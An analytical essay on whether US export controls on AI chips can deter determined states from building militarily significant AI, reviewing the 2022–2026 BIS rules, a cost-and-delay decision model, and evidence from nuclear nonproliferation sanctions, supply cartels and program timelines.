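# Whether Raising the Cost of Compute Deters Determined States from Dangerous AI

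## Compute controls and what deterring a state means

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It depends on how many chips a developer has, how good they are and how long they run. Compute controls are rules that limit who may buy, make or remotely use these chips. They can take the form of export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad and to whom. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls to AI chips, chiefly to keep the best ones out of China.

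Chips reach excluded buyers through third countries (diversion), Chinese firms have rented access abroad to chips they could not buy, and Chinese manufacturers sell home-made replacements (domestic substitution). A state under a compute control can therefore usually still get compute, but it has to pay more, wait longer or accept lower quality. It is an open question whether these obstacles can stop a state from building militarily significant AI, meaning AI that would materially change what its armed forces or intelligence services can do. Chip controls have existed for only four years, so most of the evidence comes from governments' efforts since the 1940s to keep nuclear weapons technology from one another. Some nuclear programs continued at enormous expense, and governments gave others up.

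### Chips, training and the supply chain

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by those numbers, layer after layer. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands at once. To stay busy, the chip also has to fetch numbers from memory quickly, so it uses high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the chip also has to exchange results with other chips.

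During training, thousands of closely linked chips process huge quantities of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's numbers a little at each step. Running the finished model takes far less compute per use, but each use takes compute again, and the chips can be spread across many places. A control that keeps a developer from assembling a big cluster therefore makes it hard to train a leading model. It does less to limit the use of a model that is already trained, because the developer needs only enough chips for its own users, and a military staff has far fewer users than a public chatbot.

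Chips with finer circuits calculate faster and more efficiently. This is one reason why *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats advanced chips as a security concern. Older chips can do the same calculations, but it takes more of them, more electricity and more time. Using more chips can therefore make up for lower quality, but only up to some size, beyond which the work of coordinating them cancels the gain.

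Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Two South Korean firms and one American firm dominate high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and depends heavily on experience that engineers build up over successive generations of chips, so most competitors have dropped out and newcomers start far behind. The Dutch government blocks exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that should in principle keep China from producing two- and three-nanometer chips, the newest generations.

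This concentration lets the United States regulate goods that never enter the country. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made items if their makers used American technology, software or tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) explains that manufacturers outside the United States produce many of the controlled chips but rely on American inputs to do it.

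### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American policy let firms throughout the semiconductor supply chain sell a range of products and services in China. The October 2022 rule restricted the high end of this trade by requiring a license to send China certain high-performance chips or computers containing them. It also covered chipmaking equipment, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and help from Americans to China's advanced chip plants. BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. Its reasons were largely military. BIS said China was using advanced computing for battlefield planning, autonomous systems, signals intelligence, and the calculations behind nuclear and missile design. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens. A January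 2023 update, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), added Macau.

The 2022 thresholds covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by rewriting the thresholds. It also extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there. Exporters now had to check where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country counted as Chinese. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), similarly revised the controls on chipmaking machines. All three rules took effect before their public comment periods ended. According to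 GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, BIS did this partly to avoid stockpiling.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, including some foreign-made equipment. The 2022 rule had covered both chips China might buy and chips it might make, while the 2024 rule focused more on production. BIS wrote that Beijing had responded to the earlier restrictions by paying for research, extra factories and domestic toolmakers.

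The Biden administration issued two rules in January 2025, in its last days. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule told chip manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-center chip unless they could show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system and controlled the trained weights of some AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule never operated. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but BIS suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until January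 10, 2027.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The rule limits eligible chips' memory speed and sets an upper limit of 21,000 on their "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen who uses the chips remotely. The presumption of denial still applies to better chips and to H200s shipped from outside the United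 States. In the same week, a presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on imports of covered chips meant for customers outside the country, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported. Because the testing must take place in the United States, an H200 made in Taiwan is subject to the tariff on its way to China.

The newest rule, as of early December 2026, took effect on November 19 and covers rented computing capacity. BIS had held since 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could therefore lawfully use a data center in Malaysia, for example, full of chips that could not lawfully be shipped to the company itself. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license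 to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. (Following an executive order, the text uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.) "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data center or a linked group, or roughly 760 H200s at a little under 16,000 TPP each. Data centers that already provide such customers with more than that have 90 days to get a license. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users, because it considers them a lesser threat.

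The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in those countries if the exporter files reports. The rule also narrows the ways chip manufacturers can overcome the 2025 presumption, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Some of this could still change, because the comment period ends on January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

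### Why a leaky ban works like a tax

Officials have defended these rules with at least three aims, which they don't always keep apart: denying China the compute entirely, delaying its access until the United States has moved on, and making it pay more. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule with the first two aims within a few lines, saying that the best chips are not for sale to an enemy and that the rule will help protect America's lead. The January rule fits the second aim much better than the first, because BIS wrote there of making sure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which is a much weaker goal than denial.

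Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes a rival theory to David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar. The theory holds that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own, so very tight controls would defeat their own purpose. This disagreement helps explain why the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) still asks how to measure success.

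What a control can achieve depends less on its aim than on the routes it leaves open. Suppose a unit of compute costs *p* on the open market. A buyer under a ban can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, use more of an inferior domestic chip, or buy a permitted model one step down. Each route has its own cost per unit of useful compute, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, counting delay and risk as well as money. The buyer takes the cheapest, so the ban adds

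surcharge = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …) − *p*.

In this sense, a leaky ban acts as a tax, and "cost-raising" refers to that effect from here on. Closing a loophole therefore raises the price of compute only to that of the next-cheapest route. If renting in Southeast Asia was a Chinese lab's cheapest way to get compute, the November rule costs the lab the difference between renting and its next-cheapest option; otherwise, the rule costs it nothing.

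Compute controls differ from a tax in two ways. First, a tax rate is usually the same for the first unit and the millionth, but the surcharge from a control rises with the size of the order, because smugglers can carry a few thousand chips much more easily than a few hundred thousand. Above some size, there may be no way to get the compute at any price, and the control then denies access altogether. The same rule can therefore raise the price of a small military project but block a giant training run. Second, the surcharge from a ban goes to smugglers, landlords and rival chipmakers, and the chipmakers can use it to offer a cheaper alternative. Washington's 25 percent tariff on H200s is the exception, since it is an actual tax and the revenue goes to the Treasury.

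Suppose a hypothetical state has budgeted $10 billion for compute and a control raises the price by half. The state can spend $15 billion and lose no time, or it can keep to its budget, get two-thirds of the compute, and wait six months for a training run that would have taken four. Either way, it can still build what it planned. Better algorithms also offset the surcharge by reducing the compute a given capability requires. If they halve that requirement every year, they cancel a 50 percent price rise in about seven months. The country imposing the control gets the better algorithms too, so its lead may survive. But if the worry is an absolute capability, such as help with designing a weapon, the control delays it by about seven months.

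### Deterrence, delay and abandonment

Deterring a state means causing it not to start a program, or to give one up, because of the costs it expects. A state that is merely delayed still wants the technology, keeps working on it, and will have it later. Denial means the state cannot get the technology at any price, even though it still wants it. BIS has mostly framed its chip rules as limits on what China is able to do, which fits denial and delay. The rules might also deter China, but that would need separate evidence.

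A government may abandon a weapons program because it costs too much, because an enemy collapsed, because an ally offered protection, or because new leaders never wanted the weapon. Only the first of these is deterrence by cost. The causes can also combine. Suppose controls have delayed a program for ten years, and it is still unfinished when a new government arrives. The new government can cancel it more easily than it could give up a finished weapon. The delay then mattered a great deal, although no one abandoned the program because of the higher cost alone.

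Whether a state is "determined" has to be judged on evidence other than whether it persisted. Otherwise, "higher costs do not stop determined states" is true by definition, and no case could count against it. The evidence could be the threats the state faced, what it was already spending before the control came in, what it gave up to do so, and whether it had another way to meet the same need. A determined state is then one that, on this evidence, values the capability so highly that ordinary cost increases should not change its choice. This makes the claim testable, because a state that looked determined might still quit when costs rise. The definition also leaves open the possibility that an extraordinary cost would stop such a state.

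China looks highly determined on this sort of evidence. BIS cited its announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, and later wrote that Chinese leaders had sought a semiconductor industry free of foreign suppliers "for decades". Both commitments predate the controls, so they are evidence of determination separate from China's persistence under them. However, both accounts come from the agency that was making the case for controls. They also show a determination to lead in AI and chips generally, which is weaker evidence about any particular military system. A government could hold to that general goal whatever the price and still be quite sensitive to price when deciding whether to build a particular system.

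### What a nuclear weapons program needs

A nuclear weapons program needs scientists and engineers, a workable design, a means of delivery such as an aircraft or missile, and years of steady money and political backing. The bottleneck is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. The basic physics has been public for decades, but nobody can mine fissile material in usable form, and making it takes large, specialized plants that are slow to build and hard to hide. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, spent roughly four-fifths of its budget on the sites that produced the material and only about 4 percent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Technology denial (withholding equipment, materials or know-how to hinder a weapons program) has therefore concentrated on production plants and their parts.

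A state can get the material for a nuclear weapon by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is the wrong isotope, or variety, for a weapon, and enrichment raises the share of the right one. Early enrichment plants were enormous, but the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine, later did the same job in much less space and with much less electricity. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in uranium fuel inside a nuclear reactor, and a separate chemical plant extracts it from the used fuel. Civilian nuclear power also needs reactors and enriched fuel, though the fuel is far less enriched. A government can therefore make progress on either route before it commits to building a weapon. Scholars call keeping the option open "exploration" and a dedicated effort to build a weapon "pursuit".

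## How higher costs affect the decision to start a program

A government that moves from exploration to pursuit takes on a large bill and a long wait for a weapon it may never get. Suppose it weighs the choice as an investor would. It then starts a program when

*p* × *V* × e^(−*rT*) > *C* + *S*.

*V* is what the finished weapon would be worth to the government, *p* is the chance that the program succeeds, and *T* is the number of years until it does. The discount rate *r* is the percentage by which the government marks down a benefit for each year of waiting. *C* is the cost of the program, and *S* is the penalties, such as sanctions, that other states impose because of it. The left side is the expected benefit in today's terms, and the right side is the program's cost plus the penalties.

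Export controls and other supply-side measures raise *C*, lengthen *T* and may lower *p*. A threat of sanctions raises *S*. An ally that promises protection lowers *V* because a protected state has less need for its own weapon.

The numbers in the table below are invented and the units are arbitrary. Throughout, *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 5 percent. The waits of 7 and 17 years are close to how long earlier and later nuclear programs took on average.

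| Situation | *V* | *T* | Expected benefit | *C* + *S* | Does the state start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and quick | 100 | 7 | 42 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Yes |
| Cost doubles | 100 | 7 | 42 | 20 + 0 = 20 | Yes |
| Cost doubles, with penalties | 100 | 7 | 42 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Yes |
| Cost doubles, with a long wait | 100 | 17 | 26 | 20 + 0 = 20 | Yes |
| Cost doubles, with a long wait and penalties | 100 | 17 | 26 | 20 + 15 = 35 | No |
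| The same, but the state wants the weapon more | 300 | 17 | 77 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Yes |

Doubling the cost does not deter this state by itself, because the expected benefit was four times the original cost. Ten more years of waiting have a larger effect, removing about 40 percent of the benefit, but the remaining 26 still exceeds the doubled cost of 20. The state stays out only when it faces the long wait, the higher cost and the penalties together.

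Solving the rule for *V* shows that a state will start a program only if the weapon is worth at least (*C* + *S*) / (*p* × e^(−*rT*)) to it. In the top row, that threshold is about 24. Doubling the cost raises it to 47, which deters only states that value the weapon between 24 and 47. The long wait, higher cost and penalties together raise it to 136. A determined state values the weapon far above the threshold. To deter a state with *V* = 300, the full price would have to exceed 77, or the wait would have to reach almost 33 years with the price still at 35.

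The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 10 percent instead of 5, a 17-year wait reduces the expected benefit for the *V* = 100 state to 11, and the doubled cost then deters it without any penalties. An urgent threat therefore has two opposing effects on a government's decision. The government wants the weapon more, but a weapon that arrives in 17 years does little about a danger it expects in five, so it may look for protection elsewhere.

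The rule also assumes that whoever decides bears the costs. The political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that officials in a nuclear bureaucracy may want a weapons program for their own reasons, including a bigger budget. For those officials, part of *C* is a benefit, and an export control that makes the program more expensive might not bother them.

### Bargaining and preventive attack

So far *S* has been a fixed number, but a rival decides how to respond as the program develops. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model this in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can invest in a nuclear program, and its rival sees the program's progress only imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the rival watches until it thinks the weapon is close, then attacks. The outcome depends heavily on luck, because neither side controls when the program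 will advance or when the rival will find out. Some states finish a weapon before their rival expects it, and some rivals start a war over a program that was further from a weapon than they feared.

In the model, *V* is the present value of the larger share a state gets in every later period by having the bomb. The two states repeatedly divide something both want, and a refused offer means war. Bas and Coe prove that once one state has the bomb, its rival keeps a share equal to the rival's chance of winning a war plus the cost of war to the state with the bomb. The two don't fight, because both do better by dividing. The bomb reduces the rival's chance of winning, and so reduces the rival's share. If the resulting gain to the bomb's owner is worth 5 a year forever and the discount rate is 5 percent, *V* is 5 / 0.05 = 100.

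Delay can be a much more effective deterrent when a program is at risk of attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program runs a 3 percent risk each year of an attack that destroys it. This lowers the expected benefit as much as raising the discount rate from 5 to 8 percent. The benefit of a program that takes 17 years falls from 26 to 15, so a cost of 20 now deters the state even without sanctions. If the program takes 7 years, the benefit is still 34. The threat is real, since Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But the calculation spreads the risk evenly over the years, whereas the rival in Bas and Coe's model waits until the end of the program to attack. In that model, a longer program is riskier only insofar as the rival has more time to learn how far it has progressed.

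A rival can also pay a state not to build. It must offer at least what the state expects to gain from going ahead, which is the left side of the rule minus the right. In the top row of the table, that gain is 32, and it falls to 22 after the cost doubles. If the rival would pay 25 but not 32, doubling the cost changes the outcome by making a deal possible, even though it does not deter the state by itself. This may be the most useful effect of a moderate cost increase.

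A deal is harder to reach than this implies, however. In separate work on nonproliferation agreements, Bas and Coe find that the two sides can reach one only if a damaging conflict would otherwise follow, and are most likely to when the program is rudimentary or seems nearly finished. The threat behind a late deal is immediate war instead of sanctions, but the deal must also offer the state more. A state that expects such an offer will turn down an early deal and keep working on its program.

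This is a problem for raising costs, because a control that slows a program without ending it may keep it in the middle stage for longer, when a deal is least likely. And if a state expects large concessions for giving up a nearly finished program, it may start one that it would otherwise have thought too expensive. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the 2016 paper, makes a related point that sabotage, better intelligence and missile defense may discourage one would-be nuclear state but encourage another. Better intelligence, for example, might let a rival wait longer before attacking, which would make the early years of a program safer for the state pursuing it.

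### Sanctions and the selection effect

The main statistical test of whether *S* deters comes from the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who compiled a dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions. Sanctions against nuclear programs seem at first to fail. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts only three successes in 22 cases where a program was already running. Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, calls this "a pretty dismal success rate" in a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002.

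Yet Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that if the threat of sanctions is effective, the sanctions actually imposed will have a low success rate. Leaders think about sanctions before they start a program. Those with a lot to lose never start, so Washington never has to sanction them and they never enter the dataset. This selection effect removes most of the successes from the data and leaves only the states that expected sanctions and decided to bear them.

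The decision rule reproduces this selection effect. If ten hypothetical states value a weapon at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and all of them have access to the cheap, quick program from the table, eight of them start. A credible threat of penalties worth 15 raises the threshold from 24 to about 59, so only the five states that value the weapon most start. All five suffer the penalties and none of them quits, because each had already accounted for them when deciding to start. Someone who studied only the sanctions that were carried out would find no successes in five attempts, although the threat had prevented three of the eight programs.

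Other sanctions research supports the same conclusion. In the early 2000s, Irfan Nooruddin built a statistical model of sanctions in general that jointly estimates whether a government imposes them and whether they succeed. He found that the unmeasured factors that make sanctions more likely also make them less likely to work.

But the 3-in-22 record does not prove that the threat deterred anyone, because sanctions on a running program would often fail even without selection. An advanced program has less left to pay and less time left to wait. In the table, the long wait, doubled cost and penalties together kept one state from starting. If that state had started anyway and had five years and 6 units of cost remaining, it would continue, because its expected benefit would be 47 against a remaining cost plus penalties of 21. Miller's argument therefore depends on evidence about which states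 start programs, and especially which do not.

Miller uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 to examine which ones pursued nuclear weapons. The key variable is a country's dependence on the United States, which he measures by its trade with the US, the economic and military aid it receives, and the American troops on its soil. Dependence should matter mainly once the threat of sanctions is credible, and Miller dates that credibility to the laws Congress passed from the mid-1970s. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that under such laws the president must make a determination when reliable information shows a violation, and cannot simply decline to apply them. One of these laws, the Glenn Amendment, cuts off a wide range of assistance and trade.

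The results fit the theory. After 1976, states that depended more on the United States were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even when Miller controls for ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire them. Ratification also lowered the odds. In his doctoral dissertation, Miller (2014) concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely explains the decline in proliferation over time. The raw counts show a similar pattern. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, while only Iran and Iraq, which barely depended on the United States, did so after 1980.

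Two starts are weak evidence that dependence affects a state's decision to start a program. If half the world's states had low dependence and dependence had no effect, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both starters came from that half. The better evidence is that several dependent states had wanted nuclear weapons before the laws, and that no state firmly aligned with the United States has begun a program since the late 1970s.

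Miller can also account for the exceptions. Sanctions on a running program can work if the country's leaders thought the United States would not impose them, or if the sanctions hurt more than they had expected. Taiwan and South Korea, which started before the laws and later stopped, fit the first explanation. Iraq and, for a time, Iran fit the second, because they faced sanctions from many countries, not only the United States. The exceptions have something in common, which supports the theory, but there are so few of them that it is not hard to find an explanation that covers them all.

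### What else separates dependent states from the rest

Miller's measure of dependence mixes American leverage over a country with American protection of it. A country that hosts American troops has more to lose if the United States turns against it, which raises *S*. It also has an ally likely to defend it, which lowers *V*. Either would keep it from starting a program, but only the first is deterrence by cost. Trade as a measure of dependence has a similar problem. Etel Solingen argues that governments integrated into the world economy have their own reasons to avoid nuclear weapons, and such governments will tend to trade more with the United States. Miller himself expects dependent states to be more sensitive to norms that the United States promotes, which is an influence separate from cost.

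The timing supports his argument. American troops and trade were there before 1976, so if protection or openness alone explained restraint, dependence should have restrained states just as strongly in the earlier years. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because much else changed in the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, describes in Asterisk how the United States reiterated its security guarantees to allies after India's 1974 nuclear test, while exporters tightened their rules and more countries joined the NPT. He thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of the pressure. Bell (2023) attributes American success to the country's material power and to a domestic consensus that let policymakers use their tools "in tandem", which also makes it hard to tell which tool was effective.

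In Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, Fuhrmann suggests that the NPT may have changed the rules for everyone when it took effect in 1970, including states that had not ratified it. That change would be hard to separate statistically from the one in 1976, because the two periods overlap almost completely. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programs between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was not enough. This is a good answer to the claim that the NPT deterred states by itself, but it doesn't show whether sanctions would have worked without the treaty.

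Julia Macdonald raises the harder problem that Miller mostly infers what leaders thought from what they did. A government may believe a threat and still carry on, perhaps because it expects to keep its program secret. Miller agrees that more documents from the target governments would have improved the book. Jayita Sarkar, a historian, doubts that the threat was as firm as the laws suggest. President Carter used waivers to keep nuclear fuel flowing to India, and Washington overlooked Pakistan's program while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but maintains that American policy became much stricter than it had been before 1964.

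Selection also occurs when countries choose whom to sanction. Kaplow (2015) finds that other countries are less likely to sanction or attack a state that pursues nuclear weapons if its treaty memberships suggest strong support for nonproliferation. The states in the sanctions record are therefore partly those that others already distrusted, which is another reason the record provides little evidence about how a more ordinary state would react.

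The prospect of American penalties probably kept some states from starting programs, though how many is much less clear. The evidence best describes states with close ties to the United States and another source of security, so it offers little reason to expect that penalties would deter a rival great power.

To deter a state, a penalty must also be one the state can avoid by holding back, and export controls often fail to meet this condition. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that Washington has damaged the assurance that states that hold back will avoid penalties. Iraq remained under sanctions after it dismantled its weapons programs, NATO helped overthrow Libya's leader eight years after he gave his up, and the United States left its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while Iran was complying.

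Rewards have to be conditional in the same way. In the roundtable, Coe argues that offers to France and Pakistan failed because both expected to receive the benefits whatever they did. Anything a state suffers or receives either way cancels out of the decision rule. The American chip controls mostly depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether Beijing has held back from a particular military system. They can raise *C* and *T* for such a system but add little to *S*.

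### The market for nuclear technology

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe looks instead at supply, assuming that some states want the bomb and asking when they can buy what they need. The most important goods are plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Sellers compete for market share, so a buyer with many possible suppliers can play them off against one another to get lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions.

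Great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", try to stop this by organizing the sellers into a cartel whose members agree not to sell the most sensitive plants and to require inspections of the rest. But a cartel works only if the great powers cooperate, and they cooperate less when their rivalry is intense or when there are more of them. Gheorghe predicts that nuclear weapons will spread fastest when several great powers compete intensely and slowest when there is only one.

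India is her example of a buyer's market. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran the country's nuclear program, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then volunteered details of what the Soviets could offer. They also let Britain know enough about their talks with France to worry it, and Britain supplied a better reactor design on easier terms. India refused to put its imports under international inspection. It produced the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water and separated it with American technology.

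To test the theory more broadly, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She divides the record into three periods:

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, intense rivalry | 7 | One every 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | Two, milder rivalry | 2 | One every 8 years |
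| 1991–2014 | One | 1 gained, 1 given up | One in 24 years |

The raw counts exaggerate the change somewhat because the periods differ in length, but the average pace also slowed. The slowdown coincided with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the cartel that Washington and Moscow began to set up in 1975, and with a collapse in sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Gheorghe counts India as a nuclear state from 1974, when it conducted a test it described as a peaceful explosion, but some scholars do not. If India is counted from 1998 instead, the totals become six, two and a net gain of one, a gentler decline.

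Three periods are very few cases for a theory about the international system. None of them had several great powers, so Gheorghe's prediction that proliferation will increase as the world moves toward having several is untested. The number of states seeking either a weapon or the ability to build one quickly also fell, from twelve in the late 1970s to one, Saudi Arabia, by 2014. Gheorghe's theory is about access and does not require demand to fall. The decision rule suggests one possible link between access and demand, since a government that cannot buy an enrichment plant would have to wait longer and be less likely to succeed, and so may not start. But demand could equally have fallen for the reasons Miller and Robichaud give.

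Gheorghe and Miller are explaining much the same decline, and each doubts the other's main cause. Gheorghe argues that a determined state under sanctions can still buy the technology as long as someone is willing to sell it. Miller asks why supply controls would stop only states aligned with the United States from starting programs, when the Soviet Union and the major European suppliers belonged to the cartel too. I think that is a strong objection if the issue is which states start programs, but Gheorghe counts the states that finished them. Sanctions may explain why states aligned with the United States didn't start programs, while the cartel helps explain why few of the remaining states got the bomb.

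It is uncertain how well the cartel worked in its early years. Macdonald notes that by some accounts it had little effect until the 1990s, and Sarkar stresses that the United States struggled to restrain European exporters. Miller counts seven countries that received enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980, but finds no clear case of a European government transferring such technology afterward.

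### Foreign assistance

If higher costs deter states from starting a nuclear weapons program, states that receive foreign help, which lowers the cost, should be more likely to start one. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) summarizes several statistical studies that find this pattern. Fuhrmann found that states with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation are more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig found a similar link for what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. Other researchers found one for technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency and for a country's own uranium, scientists and engineers.

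Fuhrmann and Kroenig disagree about which kinds of nuclear help are dangerous. Fuhrmann argues that even ordinary civilian cooperation is, because it trains people and lowers the expected cost of a later weapons program. Kroenig limits the danger to help with fissile material, weapon designs, and enrichment or reprocessing technology. His examples are Soviet help to China from 1958 to 1960, French help to Israel from 1959 to 1965, and Chinese help to Pakistan, which included a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. At a Carnegie Endowment event, he argued that help with an ordinary power reactor poses less of a threat.

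Kroenig's kind of assistance removes the bottleneck, so it shortens *T* and raises *p* as well as lowering *C*, whereas training a few physicists mostly lowers *C*. This fits his finding that such assistance is very important. But he also argues that suppliers help states with which they share an enemy. France helped Israel because it resented Egypt's role in Algeria, and China helped Pakistan because it worried about India. States with dangerous enemies want the bomb more in the first place, so the recipients probably had a high *V* before any help arrived. Some of the apparent effect of assistance may therefore come from having a dangerous enemy.

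The same is true of civilian nuclear agreements if governments that already want a weapon sign more of them. In India's case, the order of events is fairly clear. Gheorghe concludes that imported technology made India able to build a weapon, but that India wanted one mostly because of China's 1964 test and the insecurity it caused.

Miller's 2017 article tests the civilian link directly and finds that countries with nuclear energy programs, meaning power reactors in operation or under construction, have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programs were not significantly more likely to succeed. This does not quite contradict Fuhrmann, since a country can sign many cooperation agreements without building a power reactor. But if cheaper technology were enough to tempt governments into pursuing weapons, those with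 energy programs should have done so more often, because the programs supply trained staff, plutonium in used fuel, and a respectable reason to buy enrichment equipment.

Miller's explanation is that energy programs raise the political risks of seeking a weapon as they lower the technical barriers. Reactors and the foreign purchases they require give intelligence agencies more to watch, so a secret weapons program is easier to detect. A country that relies on nuclear trade also has more to lose from sanctions. In the rule, *C* falls and *S* rises. Miller calls the evidence for both mechanisms preliminary. Even so, the finding is a reason not to judge a control by technical cost alone, because a state that builds everything itself spends more but is also harder to monitor and less exposed to sanctions.

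Other critics, among whom Miller lists Alexander Montgomery, doubt that nuclear assistance always helps the recipient. Montgomery's chapter "Stop Helping Me" concerns cases in which assistance impeded the program it was meant to advance. Some governments also turn down some or all of what they are offered. In 1987, the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad, offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges, and Iran bought only a few. Two years later, one of Khan's associates tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa, which already had nuclear weapons, and its government decided that the price was too high.

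## Whether denial slowed nuclear programs under way

A control that does not deter a government may still add to *T*, the number of years its program needs. Nuclear programs have become slower. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts 17 states that pursued the bomb. All seven that started before 1970 got it, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started between 1970 and 2010, three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, after about 17 years on average. Six had given up, and the outcome of Iran's program was still undecided.

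Most experts had expected the reverse. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little trouble making nuclear bombs. As late as 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear program, wrote that a well-industrialized country with enough money and determination could make one in less than three years, though no country in Hymans's record has done it that fast.

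| Started | Got the bomb (years taken) | Gave up (years until then) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1964 | United States (3), Soviet Union (4), Britain (6), France (6), China (9), India (10), Israel (15) | None | None |
| 1970–2001 | South Africa (5), Pakistan (18), North Korea (29) | Syria (6), South Korea (8), Iraq (9), Brazil (12), Yugoslavia (13), Libya (33) | Iran (26) |

Hymans measures each project from the government's decision to pursue the bomb until its first successful test, the deployment of working weapons if there was no test, or the decision to give up. He took most of his dates from a list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, with a few changes. He left out Argentina because his own research convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He counted Yugoslavia because its president, Tito, ordered one in 1974, and he added Syria, whose suspected reactor became public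 knowledge only in 2007. He dated North Korea's success to its second test, in 2009, because the first, in 2006, had failed.

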